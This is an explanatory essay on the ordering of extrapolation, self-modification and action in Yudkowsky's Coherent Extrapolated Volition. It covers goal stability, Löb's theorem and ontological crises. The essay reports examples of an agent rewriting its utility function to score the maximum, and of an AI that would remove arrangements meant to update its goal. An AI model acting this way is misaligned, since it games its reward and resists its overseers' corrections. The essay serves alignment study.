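# The order of value extrapolation, self-modification and action in Coherent Extrapolated Volition

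## What is coherent extrapolated volition, and what has to be put in order?

Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had matured further together. He proposed it in a 2004 essay of the same name for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The programmers would write a procedure for working out what humanity would want, and the AI would carry it out. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, counts CEV among the early versions of indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to find the right goal when nobody can write it down.

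The reason for such a roundabout method is that people's current wishes make bad instructions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later restatement on a website of explanatory articles, uses the ancient Greeks as its example. Greeks who gave a superintelligence their own values would have told it to arrange glorious deaths in battle, and later generations would have had to live with that. People today may be making mistakes of the same size without knowing which ones. (The same article advises against CEV as the goal of anyone's first advanced AI.)

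### A decision and a volition

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. A friend who knows where it is and still gives him box A does what Fred asked, but Fred gets an empty box.

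Only one fact separates this Fred from the Fred who chooses correctly, so most people would skip the intermediate step and say that he wants box B. In the same essay's next example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and he faces the harder question of what the code of a Friendly AI (Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose effects on humanity are good) should look like. To answer it, Fred would have to learn whole disciplines his people lack and face moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. He might also have to become smarter. That would take years, and different educations would probably lead him to different code. Even so, Fred already has wishes that bear on the question; for example, he would not want anyone to build a machine that converts the solar system into paperclips.

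Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far a volition can be trusted. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. *Spread* is how unpredictable the volition is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as with someone who would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. The box B example has a short distance and almost no spread, while the AI code example has a large distance and a wide spread.

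A person's volition can't be observed directly, so the AI has to compute it. The AI starts from a scan of Fred's brain or an approximate model of his mind, adds what it knows and Fred doesn't, and estimates what Fred would want. This computation is the extrapolation. Calling a program an extrapolation doesn't guarantee that its output is Fred's volition. Yudkowsky's example is a program that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves. The result depends on which changes the program makes to the modelled Fred, and CEV names four.

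### The four idealisations

The boxes example illustrates "knew more". "Thought faster" covers mistakes people can make even when they have all the facts. For example, a person might plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would see and prefer a simpler method. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to include thinking better, for instance with more neurons.

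"Were more the people we wished we were" is harder to accept because it changes the person's character. For example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. The AI inspects a model of Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to be free of hatred. If the AI reduces the hatred in the model, the modelled Fred is horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition. Fred's own wish about what sort of person to be justifies this change, and a different wish would justify a different one.

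The last idealisation, "had grown up farther together", concerns social influence. People form their views by arguing with and imitating one another, so extrapolating each person alone would miss any kindness they learn from others. The AI therefore has to model a society. Yudkowsky concedes that predicting a society in detail is probably intractable, though he thinks it no more so than predicting a single mind.

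In principle, the AI estimates what opinions each person would hold if their mind were upgraded with new knowledge, a year of thinking, and then fifty years of growing up. No actual person goes through these upgrades. Yudkowsky wants to define them so exactly that their result becomes a question of fact, which an AI can approximate with ordinary reasoning about evidence. It is unclear whether anyone can define them that exactly. Arbital concedes that even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" look complicated and value-laden.

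### What "coherent" adds

The extrapolated wishes of billions of people will still conflict in places, and "coherent" means that the AI should act only where they agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, however well informed, would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might disagree forever about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and take no action on toppings. The term does not imply that human wishes will turn out to agree. Yudkowsky, quoted on the CEV reference page of the forum LessWrong, denies that an extrapolated volition must be coherent. Where it could settle on several outcomes, he says, the AI should keep the acceptable options open and not choose among them.

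Agreement here is a matter of degree and depends on more than how many people share a preference. Yudkowsky supposes that a firm, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. He also allows that there may be nothing humanity wants in the required sense, in which case the AI must not produce an answer by computing something else without saying so.

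The result of an extrapolation can't be checked against an independent answer. *Position* (2026), which argues for a different target for AI, describes CEV as "volitional all the way down", because the standard of correctness is still what humanity would want. Someone who doubts the result can look for errors of fact or method in the computation, but can find out what people would want only from the extrapolation itself.

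### Extrapolation, self-modification and action

An AI that follows CEV has to extrapolate humanity's volition, act, and modify itself. Acting includes everything the AI does to the world, from collecting data and obtaining computers to carrying out that volition at the end. Self-modification covers two quite different changes.

Self-improvement makes the AI more capable without changing its goal, while goal replacement gives it a different goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models a similar division mathematically. In the ordinary model of an agent, each action affects only the outside world. In the paper's model, each action is a pair, either (*a*, *π*) or (*a*, *u*). In both, *a* is what the agent does to the world. The policy *π* is the complete rule for choosing actions that the agent will follow from the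 next step on. The utility function *u* is the agent's next one, and it assigns each possible outcome a number whose expected value the agent tries to maximize. An agent that doesn't modify itself picks the policy or utility function it already has.

They give an example of each. The Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility, which makes it a very clear case of self-improvement. Their other agent must win at chess through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it type in a new utility function, and it chooses one that returns the maximum score whatever happens on the board.

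The formal division does not exactly match the one CEV needs. A policy change can be for the worse, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer. Behaviour alone may also fail to show which kind of change took place because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, every policy in the standard model maximises some utility function. Their utility functions depend only on what the agent does and perceives, not on which modifications it made. A goal like "run whatever code humanity would want run" is partly about the modification itself, so it does not fit the model without some reworking.

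CEV calls for both kinds of change, under very different rules. In a 2008 blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky asks for an AI that never alters itself in a way that might alter its values, with a guarantee strong enough to hold through a billion successive modifications. A few paragraphs later, he describes setting up the AI's values as an operation that combines the views humanity might hold after full reflection and then outputs "new code that overwrites the current AI". Despite the apparent conflict, the two demands are consistent if the original goal requires the overwriting, because the AI is then carrying out its goal when it lets a successor replace it. On that reading, though, the instruction to allow the replacement has to be in the goal from the start, and correctly written.

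Everitt and colleagues similarly conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. Such an agent has no motive to swap its goal for an easier one. It also has no motive to swap a bad goal for a good one, unless the change would rate better under the bad goal.

The proposal also involves another kind of self-modification, in which people change themselves. The Fred who no longer hates Steve has changed himself, and Arbital includes better "self-control or self-modification ability" among the things the AI should imagine people having. These changes happen only inside the extrapolation, so the real Fred still hates Steve and the AI's code stays the same.

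### Order of evaluation and order in time

"Which comes first?" can refer to an order of evaluation, in which each answer is needed to work out the next, or to an order in time. For example, someone with a noon flight first decides when to be at the airport, then which train will get them there by then, and then when to get up to catch that train. The events happen in the reverse order, since they get up, catch the train and then arrive at the airport.

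Yudkowsky uses the phrase "order of evaluation" for a step within the extrapolation. People have some desires they would rather not have counted, as Fred might disown his hatred. The AI therefore has to work out which desires Fred wants included in his volition before it can work out what kind of AI that volition would choose, because the choice depends on which desires are included.

Events can alternate in time, as when a person reads a little, thinks a little and reads again, but a circular order of evaluation yields no result. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the made-up word "flongy". You cannot ask what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier, because you would need the definition before you could begin.

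In CEV, the claim that the AI improves itself before it extrapolates is about time, while the claim that it cannot tell which changes to itself are good until it has extrapolated is about evaluation. Someone could hold both claims, which would put self-improvement first in one order and extrapolation first in the other.

### The puzzle

Extrapolation seems to need a very capable AI, because it involves modeling billions of minds and the society they would form. Yudkowsky thinks this is hopeless with ordinary programming and assumes a generally intelligent AI that its makers teach to do it. *Position* treats accuracy and competence as prerequisites for extrapolation. Arbital ties extrapolation even more closely to the AI's abilities, because it defines the target as what people would want if they knew everything *the AI* knew. Read literally, this means that increasing the AI's knowledge changes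 what it is supposed to compute.

But an AI probably becomes that capable by improving itself and by acting, such as by acquiring hardware, studying people and running experiments. It does those things in pursuit of some goal, and that goal needs to be a good one. Muehlhauser and Helm, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe the proposal that programmers make the AI want what humans want *before* it improves itself beyond human control, and then argue that what humans want is very hard to specify. CEV was meant to get around that difficulty by having the AI work out the specification. So the extrapolation seems to require a capable AI, which requires self-improvement and action, which in turn require a goal that only the extrapolation can supply. Starting anywhere in this circle and hoping to correct the goal later is also dangerous. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky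 explains that an AI's values may drift if it improves itself haphazardly, and that once it is clever enough to guarantee its own stability, it permanently keeps whatever values it has by then.

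## What order did the original proposal give?

Yudkowsky breaks this circle by starting with a procedure that only has to be good enough to find a better one. He spreads the full sequence across the definition of CEV, the sections on revising the procedure and the answers to readers' questions at the end. He also warns that the essay describes what he wants but not how to do it.

### The initial dynamic

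Yudkowsky calls any procedure for extrapolating a volition a "dynamic". The programmers write the initial dynamic. They need one because, as he puts it, "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." Even asking what humanity wants takes a procedure precise enough to build and good enough to answer extremely complex questions. The initial dynamic doesn't have to be the best one, because a satisfactory dynamic can work out what an optimal one would be. The programmers can spend years coding and adjusting the initial dynamic.

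The essay's introduction gives a rough order for the project. The team raises money, finds people, solves the technical problems of AI and Friendly AI, does the necessary teaching, and only then sets a superintelligence in motion. So a general AI that has learned how to extrapolate should already exist when the extrapolation of humanity begins.

Yudkowsky writes that the initial dynamic may improve itself "in obvious and straightforward ways" before it rewrites itself entirely. This is the only passage in which he puts self-improvement and replacement in order, and it permits early self-improvement without requiring it. He gives no examples. A faster way of computing the same estimate would presumably qualify, but a new rule for what counts as "knew more" presumably would not, because it would change the AI's goal. Many changes fall somewhere in between. A better model of how grief affects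 people's judgement, for example, would make the extrapolation more accurate but might also change which of a grieving person's wishes survive. Self-improvement and goal replacement are fairly easy to tell apart in an AI with an ordinary goal, but they are harder to tell apart here because the AI would be improving the procedure that defines its goal.

### What the initial dynamic is for

Yudkowsky words the main question for the initial dynamic in three ways, each more general than the last. He first asks which dynamic for extrapolating a volition people would want, then what the code of a Friendly AI should look like, and finally gives the instruction "Write a piece of code that humanity wants to run." An AI that follows the narrowest version can only return another way of extrapolating volitions, while the broadest version allows code that has nothing to do with volitions and isn't an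 AI.

His examples of what humanity's volition might write include a superintelligence, a legislative procedure, a god and a constitution. If people would not want anyone to act on their extrapolated volitions at all, the system replaces itself with something they would want, or shuts down. He thinks the initial dynamic will probably turn into something entirely different. He guesses that the successor will contain a bill of rights, perhaps one that binds every later system people vote for. But he refuses to put one into the initial dynamic, because if he wrote down ten rights, he would expect to get at least three wrong.

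Two phrases in the definition of CEV concern this kind of revision. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" covers which of a person's desires count, and "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" covers the dynamic's ability to rewrite or replace itself. Yudkowsky regards the choice of desires as a special case of the rule that the AI should be consistent under reflection, and lists it separately only because the AI has to settle it first. The AI that Fred's volition then chooses might count desires differently, and so revise the method used to choose it.

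### Steps that can't be taken back

Yudkowsky calls such a revision "renormalization" and seems to expect more than one, since he writes of "the next round" of it. He also writes that initial dynamics "should not start out having already taken one-way steps."

His main example is an AI that gives every person their own wish instead of looking for agreement across humanity. He accepts this as a final arrangement but rejects it as a starting point. Volitions that the AI extrapolates separately have no way to redesign the rules for how they interact, so they couldn't decide to become collective, and any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. A collective dynamic can still decide to hand everything over to individuals. He says he would prefer to start with the individual version if it could become collective and the collective version couldn't become individual.

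The same reasoning led him to take back part of his essay. He had proposed rules under which the AI needs more agreement to steer people towards a specific future than to prevent something. Two days later he worried that such rules would make the first design too hard to leave, because abolishing a requirement to compromise would itself require a compromise. He moved the rules out of the core of the initial dynamic, though he allowed that some version of them might return if it didn't get in the way of later revisions.

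The rule also applies to chimpanzees. The programmers would start from the humans alive today, who could decide to include chimpanzees in the next round.

This principle seems sensible, but it doesn't produce a neutral starting point. Yudkowsky concedes that different satisfactory first definitions of volition may lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. The AI might survey the possibilities and look for one that humane philosophers would think clearly better. If several acceptable ones remain, he doesn't mind which one people get, as long as they end up somewhere good to live.

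### Judging wisdom by a wiser self

One reader, Samantha Atkins, asked Yudkowsky whether the vision of a rare individual or small group might be a better goal than the collective one. She suggested that most people might even want that vision once they were wise enough. He replied that an AI can decide who is "wiser" only by using people's own judgement of wisdom. That looks circular, since a wise person's idea of wisdom is presumably better than a foolish person's. His rule is that the order of evaluation can't be recursive but "can iterate into a steady state".

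The AI starts with Fred as he is and estimates how he would define wisdom if he knew more and thought faster. This step doesn't depend on any definition of wisdom. The AI then makes its model of Fred wiser by his own definition, and asks the wiser Fred to define wisdom again. It repeats this with each new definition until the answer stops changing. Throughout, it tracks how far the modelled Fred has moved from the real one.

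Some notation, which is not Yudkowsky's, makes the rule easier to compare with the circular version. Let *w*₁ be the first definition. Let *F* be the operation of making the modelled Fred wiser by a given definition and asking him for a new one. Then

*w*ₙ₊₁ = *F*(*w*ₙ),

and the process has reached a steady state when *F*(*w*) = *w*. Someone who asks what "flongy" would mean to a flongier self is asking for a solution of *F*(*w*) = *w* without giving a *w*₁. There might be many solutions. A Fred who thinks wisdom is obedience to elders, once made more obedient, might go on thinking so for ever. A Fred who thinks wisdom is independence of mind might be equally stable. The equation can't choose between them, but starting from the real Fred does, provided that the process settles.

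The evaluation might never reach a steady state. If a reckless Fred admires caution and a cautious Fred admires daring, each round reverses the one before. Yudkowsky says only that the evaluation *can* reach a steady state, and he gives neither a limit on the number of rounds nor a special rule for cycles. His general provisions may cover the case, since Fred's reversals look like muddle and a young Friendly AI is supposed to stop rather than guess when there is too much muddle. On that reading, the rule defines wisdom for some people but leaves the question open for others.

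Iterating and recursing are easy to confuse. In LessWrong's summary, the AI would "recursively iterate" its prediction for humanity as a whole, which combines two terms that Yudkowsky was trying to distinguish.

### The two orders of evaluation

The essay comes closest to a procedure for choosing an order in its answer to a frequent question, how the dynamic forces people's volitions to cohere. Yudkowsky answers that it doesn't. He does think that the programmers may try more than one plausible definition of "want", and he sketches a rule for doing so:

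1. The AI extrapolates far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree with one another without conflicting with vetoes from their long-distance selves. (A medium-distance wish is one that a person would need long education and argument to accept, while a long-distance self is one that the present person would find incomprehensible.)
2. If that fails, the AI tries "this different order of evaluation".
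3. If that fails too, it gives up, because humanity doesn't seem to want anything.

He says this tests one quantity, how far to extrapolate, and one choice between "two possible orders of evaluation". But he doesn't say anywhere in the essay what the two orders are.

Other passages suggest what the two orders might be. The essay's one explicit order puts the question of which desires count before the question of which AI to build. These can't simply be swapped, because the AI needs the first answer to work out the second. The answer about wisdom puts knowledge and thinking before wisdom, but the AI could instead ask an uninformed Fred what wisdom is and inform him afterwards. The AI could also extrapolate each person alone before modelling how they influence one another, or do both together. These are guesses, since his sketch doesn't specify the two orders and nothing in the essay favours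 any of these candidates.

Yudkowsky says the search may look only for coherence, must cover few possibilities, and must accept an adequate result without looking for the best one. The dynamic must not create agreement where there is none, and a Last Judge has to check that the answer makes sense. The possibilities must be few because anyone who tries enough definitions of "want" will eventually find one on which people appear to agree. In the related case where programmers abandon a whole design and try another, he says they should have about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). By the same count, a free choice between two orders would give them one bit. They would have less influence than that if coherence alone decided between the orders, although they would still have picked the two candidates.

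Arbital's later account gives a more definite fallback. The AI first extrapolates everyone, then extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project and lets their joint volition approve or reject the result. If the result is rejected, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated decision-making that would disregard others if it had unchecked power. The AI then submits the new result to the contributors' volition, and a second rejection ends the attempt. This account specifies the order of the stages but not the order of evaluation inside each extrapolation, so it doesn't identify the two missing orders either.

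### Does CEV run once or keep running?

A larger ambiguity is what the AI does with its result. Yudkowsky distinguishes CEV as an initial dynamic from CEV as a "Nice Place To Live", his phrase for an arrangement people would spend their lives in. He admits in the final version of the essay that he had conflated the two while writing it. The order of the AI's steps depends on which of these purposes CEV serves.

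If CEV is only an initial dynamic, the AI extrapolates humanity's volition only to work out what code people would want run, then lets that code replace it. The successor takes any large-scale action, so goal replacement comes first, and the AI may never extrapolate anyone again. Yudkowsky's 2008 description of code that "overwrites the current AI" fits this version well.

In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, Phil Goetz asked whether CEV could lead to a decision to abandon CEV. Nick Hay replied that CEV replaces itself completely, by design, and has no significant effect on the outside world before then. Another commenter described it as making "a single decision". Yudkowsky corrected Hay only on what happens before the replacement. He said the AI might need to gather information unobtrusively "before the first overwrite", and would already need some idea of what was valuable to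 avoid doing damage while looking. The word "first" suggests he thought there might be more than one overwrite.

CEV keeps running in the version called a Nice Place to Live. Yudkowsky suggests a small set of background rules that people can learn and understand, like the present rule that everyone ages and dies. The AI would change a rule if people objected to it, or if it predicted that they would object later. He imagines the arrangement lasting "not forever, but to give humanity a breathing space to grow up". Once people's decisions no longer conflicted with their volitions, their direct votes could replace CEV. In this version the AI extrapolates, acts on a large scale early on, and extrapolates again as people change, with CEV replaced at the end.

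The two versions differ in how mistakes can be corrected. In the one-time version, an error in the extrapolation affects the choice of successor, and nobody can fix it later unless the successor allows it. The continuing version gives more chances to notice the error, but the AI acts on it in the meantime. The AI also has to account for its own effect on the future it is predicting, and Yudkowsky admits that he had not yet found an order of evaluation that keeps this from becoming an infinite recursion.

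Readers have interpreted the essay differently. In the forum discussion *You perceive, of course, that this destroys the world*, one reader asks whether the AI sets its goal once, from the humanity that exists when it starts, or keeps recalibrating as humanity changes. The reader couldn't find the answer in the essay, but thought that "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" pointed towards recalibration. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected in *SIAI CV critique* (2005) that Yudkowsky envisions a "final" state of the human future. His objection is stronger if the first run chooses something permanent. Arbital doesn't settle the matter, since it describes an open-ended mission for the AI and also mentions a "first time the CEV agent rewrites itself".

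The best reading of the corrected essay probably combines the two versions. The initial dynamic runs first, and a continuing form of CEV is one possible successor. Yudkowsky comes close to this when he says that an approximate extrapolation might be enough for "writing the successor dynamic and creating a Nice Place to Live". This reading would also explain why he keeps the background rules out of the initial dynamic. They are guesses about what people would choose, and a decent initial dynamic should be able to work them out. On this reading, Yudkowsky instructs the programmers to build only the one-time version and predicts that it will lead to the continuing one.

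### Is the extrapolation a separate stage?

In *Re: Collective Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that the AI treats its own decision process as an approximation to what extrapolated humanity would decide. He was rejecting a description of CEV, then called "collective volition", that Michael Roy Ames had posted to the SL4 mailing list that year. Ames took the volition to be data that the AI would consult before working out how to get from the present situation to the desired one. The sequence described so far has also seemed to have the AI find out what people want and then act on it.

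One of his reasons is that an AI built to satisfy human preferences could succeed by altering people until their preferences were easy to satisfy. Another is that people don't behave as if they were maximising a utility function, so there may be none for the AI to adopt. Asking what people would *decide* is more general than asking what they would want, because it covers questions such as whether to maximise anything. LessWrong's summary, in which the initial dynamic generates the AI's utility function, is closer to Ames's pipeline than to this reply.

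If the AI works as Yudkowsky describes in the message, extrapolation can't finish before self-modification begins, because the same function that represents humanity's volition also decides what happens to the AI's internal code. Each change the AI makes to itself is supposed to be one that extrapolated humanity would make, as far as the AI can tell at the time. Its early estimates would be rough, which may be why the essay allows only obvious improvements at first. Even a poor estimate of what people want could be enough to justify a faster way of doing the same calculation, but choosing a successor takes a much better one. Yudkowsky doesn't draw this connection himself, but on this reading self-improvement and extrapolation could proceed together, with larger changes permitted as the estimate improves.

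The table lists the steps in rough chronological order. "Stated" means that Yudkowsky describes the step in the essay, even if only as something the AI may do. "Implied" means that other steps depend on it, or that he mentions it without saying where it falls in the order. "Missing" means that the sequence needs something he doesn't supply.

| Step | Status | What the essay leaves open |
|---|---|---|
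| 1. The programmers write an initial dynamic and teach a general AI to extrapolate volitions. | Stated | How to do either |
| 2. The AI collects what it needs to model people's minds. | Implied | When it does this, and by what means |
| 3. The initial dynamic improves itself in obvious ways. | Stated | Which improvements count as obvious |
| 4. The AI works out which desires each person wants counted. | Stated | How much a person should know before answering |
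| 5. The AI refines ideas such as wisdom over several rounds. | Stated | What to do if they never settle |
| 6. The AI applies the four idealisations in a definite order. | Missing | Both of the orders it may try |
| 7. The AI looks for agreement among the extrapolated volitions. | Implied | Whether this follows step 6 or happens alongside it |
| 8. The AI works out what code humanity would want run. | Stated | How good the estimate must be by then |
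| 9. Someone verifies the system before its launch becomes irrevocable. | Stated | Whether this takes a Last Judge |
| 10. The successor replaces the initial dynamic. | Stated | Whether later successors follow |
| 11. Large-scale action on the world begins at a definite point. | Missing | Whether it comes before or after step 10 |
| 12. The AI extrapolates again as people change. | Implied | How often, and whether the one-time version includes it |
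| 13. People's direct votes take over. | Stated | Who or what decides that they are ready |

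## Must the AI improve itself before it can extrapolate?

The essay lets the initial dynamic improve itself before it has worked out what people want. Readers have therefore asked whether CEV means building an AI that becomes superintelligent first and friendly afterwards. A reconstruction of their worry needs three premises:

1. The AI must have humanity's volition as its goal before it becomes too powerful for people to correct.
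2. It can't have that goal until it knows what humanity's volition is.
3. Only an AI that is already too powerful for people to correct could find that out.

If all three are true, nobody can build an AI that follows CEV safely, whether the AI becomes superintelligent by improving itself or human engineers build it that way directly.

The deadline in premise 1 looks right. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) illustrates it with a genie that has enormous power and no common sense. The genie will return in fifty years to collect a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe. If nobody has a set ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone tells it. Either way, nobody can change its principles afterwards.

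Premise 3 is too strong, because roughly estimating what people want takes far less ability than choosing a successor. Even an AI with fairly modest abilities could work out that people don't want it to turn them into computer hardware. How much the AI may do based on such estimates is a separate problem.

The main reply is that premise 2 is false. Suppose a lawyer promises to carry out a will written in a language she can't read. She has that goal from the moment she promises, and she might spend a year learning the language to find out what the will says. Similarly, an AI could have the goal of doing what humanity would want, and improve itself to find out what that is.

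Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, discusses a design of this kind, which Bostrom adapted from the AI researcher Daniel Dewey. The AI considers many candidate utility functions *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and estimates the probability that each is the right one. It then rates an outcome *x* by the weighted average

*U*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*v*ᵢ is right, given the evidence) × *v*ᵢ(*x*).

The programmers write the criterion for what counts as "right". In CEV, the initial dynamic would supply it. As the AI becomes more capable, its probabilities change but the criterion stays the same. Petersen points out that this moves most of the difficulty into specifying the criterion, which nobody knows how to do in detail.

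Suppose such an AI has two equally likely candidates, and acting on the right one is worth 1 while acting on the wrong one is worth 0. Acting now is worth 0.5 on average. If the AI could first improve itself enough to identify the right candidate nine times out of ten, waiting would be worth 0.9, so it would have a reason to improve itself even without knowing which candidate is right.

The calculation changes if self-improvement might damage the criterion. Let *p* be the probability of damage, and suppose a superintelligence with a damaged criterion is worth −10. Improving first is then worth 0.9(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, which is more than 0.5 only if *p* is below about 3.7 per cent. The reply to the objection therefore works only if the AI can keep its criterion intact while almost everything else about it changes.

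### Can an AI learn what its own goal is?

Petersen raises a difficulty he calls Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume. If an AI changes its final goal for a reason, that reason must come from some deeper standard, which was its real final goal all along. If it changes its goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the AI hasn't learned anything. Either way, it seems no AI can learn a final goal.

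For CEV, the first half of the dilemma is harmless. The programmers did write a deeper standard, and the AI learns how to apply it. Petersen's own answer is similar. He draws on specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists of filling in the details of a goal that is too vague to act on. Even "maximise paperclips" needs this treatment. An AI with this goal would have to decide as it went along whether staples count, and whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts even though it could never hold paper.

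Petersen suggests that it could settle them by looking for coherence, meaning the best fit among its beliefs, possible goals and plans. He thinks this makes an ethical superintelligence more likely than Bostrom allows. But he cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could set out to maximise suffering. CEV needs more than coherence because its answer also has to be correct about what particular people would want.

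His answer creates a problem for CEV, because he argues that there is no sharp line between specifying a vague goal and choosing a new one. The programmers can't solve this just by telling the AI to keep its goal, because the AI would have to know which changes count as keeping it.

### Three ways to value a future self

Even if the programmers have written the question well enough, the AI's incentive to keep it depends on how the AI values its own future. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent that can each choose a new policy or utility function at every step.

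In a simplified version of their notation, *h* is everything the agent has done and perceived up to the end of the current step. Its current utility function and policy are *u* and π, and those it chooses for the next step are *u*′ and π′. *V*(*h*, π) is the value of the rest of the future, as rated by *u*, if π makes the decisions. *V*′ is the same except that each later step is rated by the utility function the agent has by then. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. E is an average over what the agent expects to perceive.

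| Agent | Value it gives an action | What it does if it can modify itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[*u*′(*h*) + γ*V*′(*h*, π)] | Replaces its goal with an easier one |
| Ignorant | E[*u*(*h*) + γ*V*(*h*, π)] | May damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | E[*u*(*h*) + γ*V*(*h*, π′)] | Keeps pursuing its present goal |

The chess player that gave itself the maximum score is a hedonistic agent, because it rates the future by the utility function it will have then. If γ is 0.9 and it scores 1 at every step, its total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it kept trying to win and scored 0.5 per step, its total would be only 5. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might care only about surviving to keep receiving its score.

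The ignorant agent judges the future by its current goal but assumes that its current policy will keep making its decisions even if it modifies itself. It therefore rates all modifications as equally good and might overwrite its policy with a useless one. Designers can create this agent by treating an AI as separate from the world it acts on.

The realistic agent also uses its present goal, but it predicts that the modified policy will make the later decisions. It rejects any new policy that would do worse by its present goal after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation at least a small probability, such a policy has a lower expected value than the present one. Everitt and colleagues show by induction that every policy the agent adopts will choose actions as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen. The result covers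 only situations the agent actually reaches, so a later policy might act badly in situations that should never arise.

So an AI that follows CEV should be a realistic agent, but this isn't enough. Everitt and colleagues warn that if the utility function itself changes as the agent learns, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. In the example of Fred's boxes, suppose the AI has the goal "give Fred box A", and its programmers have arranged for the goal to become "give Fred box B" if it finds the diamond in that box. Looking for the diamond can only do harm by the AI's present goal, because it might lead a future version to hand over box B. The AI would rather not look, and would remove the arrangement if it could.

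Petersen retells a human version of this conflict, which comes from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense doesn't care about any pain she will feel on a future Tuesday, so she books a painful operation for next Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday arrives she will care a great deal and cancel. To make sure the operation happens, she would have to hire thugs to drag her there.

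The programmers can avoid the conflict by giving the AI the goal "give Fred the box he would choose if he knew where the diamond was". That goal stays the same whichever box holds the diamond, and it gives the AI a good reason to look. CEV therefore has to put humanity's volition inside a single fixed goal, rather than give the AI the current best guess as a goal and plan to replace it later.

The fixed goal also has to be the right one. Everitt and colleagues measure success by the original utility function, so their theorem offers no protection if that function was wrong.

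### Trusting a smarter successor

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. A real AI can't work out in advance everything a smarter version of itself would decide, because then it would already be as smart as that version. So it has to judge the smarter version by more general features, such as its goal and how it reasons. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

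A natural approach is for the AI to take an action only after proving, in some formal system *T*, that the action achieves its goal. Suppose it plans to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's future proofs one by one, so it tries to prove in general that if *T* proves an action achieves the goal, then the action does achieve it.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. Write □φ for "*T* proves φ". The theorem applies to any system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic:

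If *T* proves (□φ → φ), then *T* proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if *T* proves ψ, then φ". If *T* proves ψ, it also proves that *T* proves ψ, and from these two results it can prove φ. We can formalize this reasoning in *T*, so *T* proves □ψ → □φ. Suppose *T* also proves □φ → φ. Then it proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So *T* proves ψ, and therefore φ.

For the AI, φ is a sentence such as "this action achieves the goal". If it could prove the general statement about its successor, it could prove that every action achieves the goal, including disastrous ones. A system that proves only true things therefore can't prove the general statement. The AI could safely approve a successor that used a weaker system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor would need an even weaker system for its own successor, and the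 AI's mathematical abilities would shrink with each generation.

This difficulty, often called the Löbian obstacle, has little to do with CEV itself. An AI with a fully specified goal, such as maximising paperclips, would have the same difficulty, so completing the extrapolation first wouldn't remove it.

An AI could also proceed without a proof, on strong evidence that its successor is safe, but small risks add up over a long series of changes. If each of the billion modifications Yudkowsky had in mind carried an independent one-in-a-billion chance of damaging the goal, the chance that at least one would damage it would be about 63 per cent. An AI that needed only a few large improvements before extrapolating would face much less risk, if it could check each one carefully.

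### When the AI's concepts change

An AI might copy its goal perfectly into its successor and still lose it. The goal refers to things in the AI's model of the world, and a more capable AI may replace that model, so the goal might no longer refer to anything. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in a 2011 paper. For instance, an AI whose goal mentions solid objects would have to decide what to do with that goal after discovering atoms.

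De Blanc's approach is to translate the goal. He treats the old and new models as sets of possible states, and looks for a way to match each new state to a mixture of old ones so that the two models respond to actions as similarly as possible. If *f*(*s* given *s*′) is the weight of the old state *s* in the mixture for the new state *s*′, the translated utility function is

*u*′(*s*′) = Σ *f*(*s* given *s*′) × *u*(*s*).

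Suppose the AI's old model describes Fred's hatred of Steve as either present, with a utility of 0, or absent, with a utility of 1. Its new model describes thousands of patterns of brain activity. If one pattern corresponds to a mixture of 70 per cent "present" and 30 per cent "absent", its translated utility is 0.3. The method matches the two models by how well they predict each other, which doesn't guarantee that the translation preserves what mattered about the hatred.

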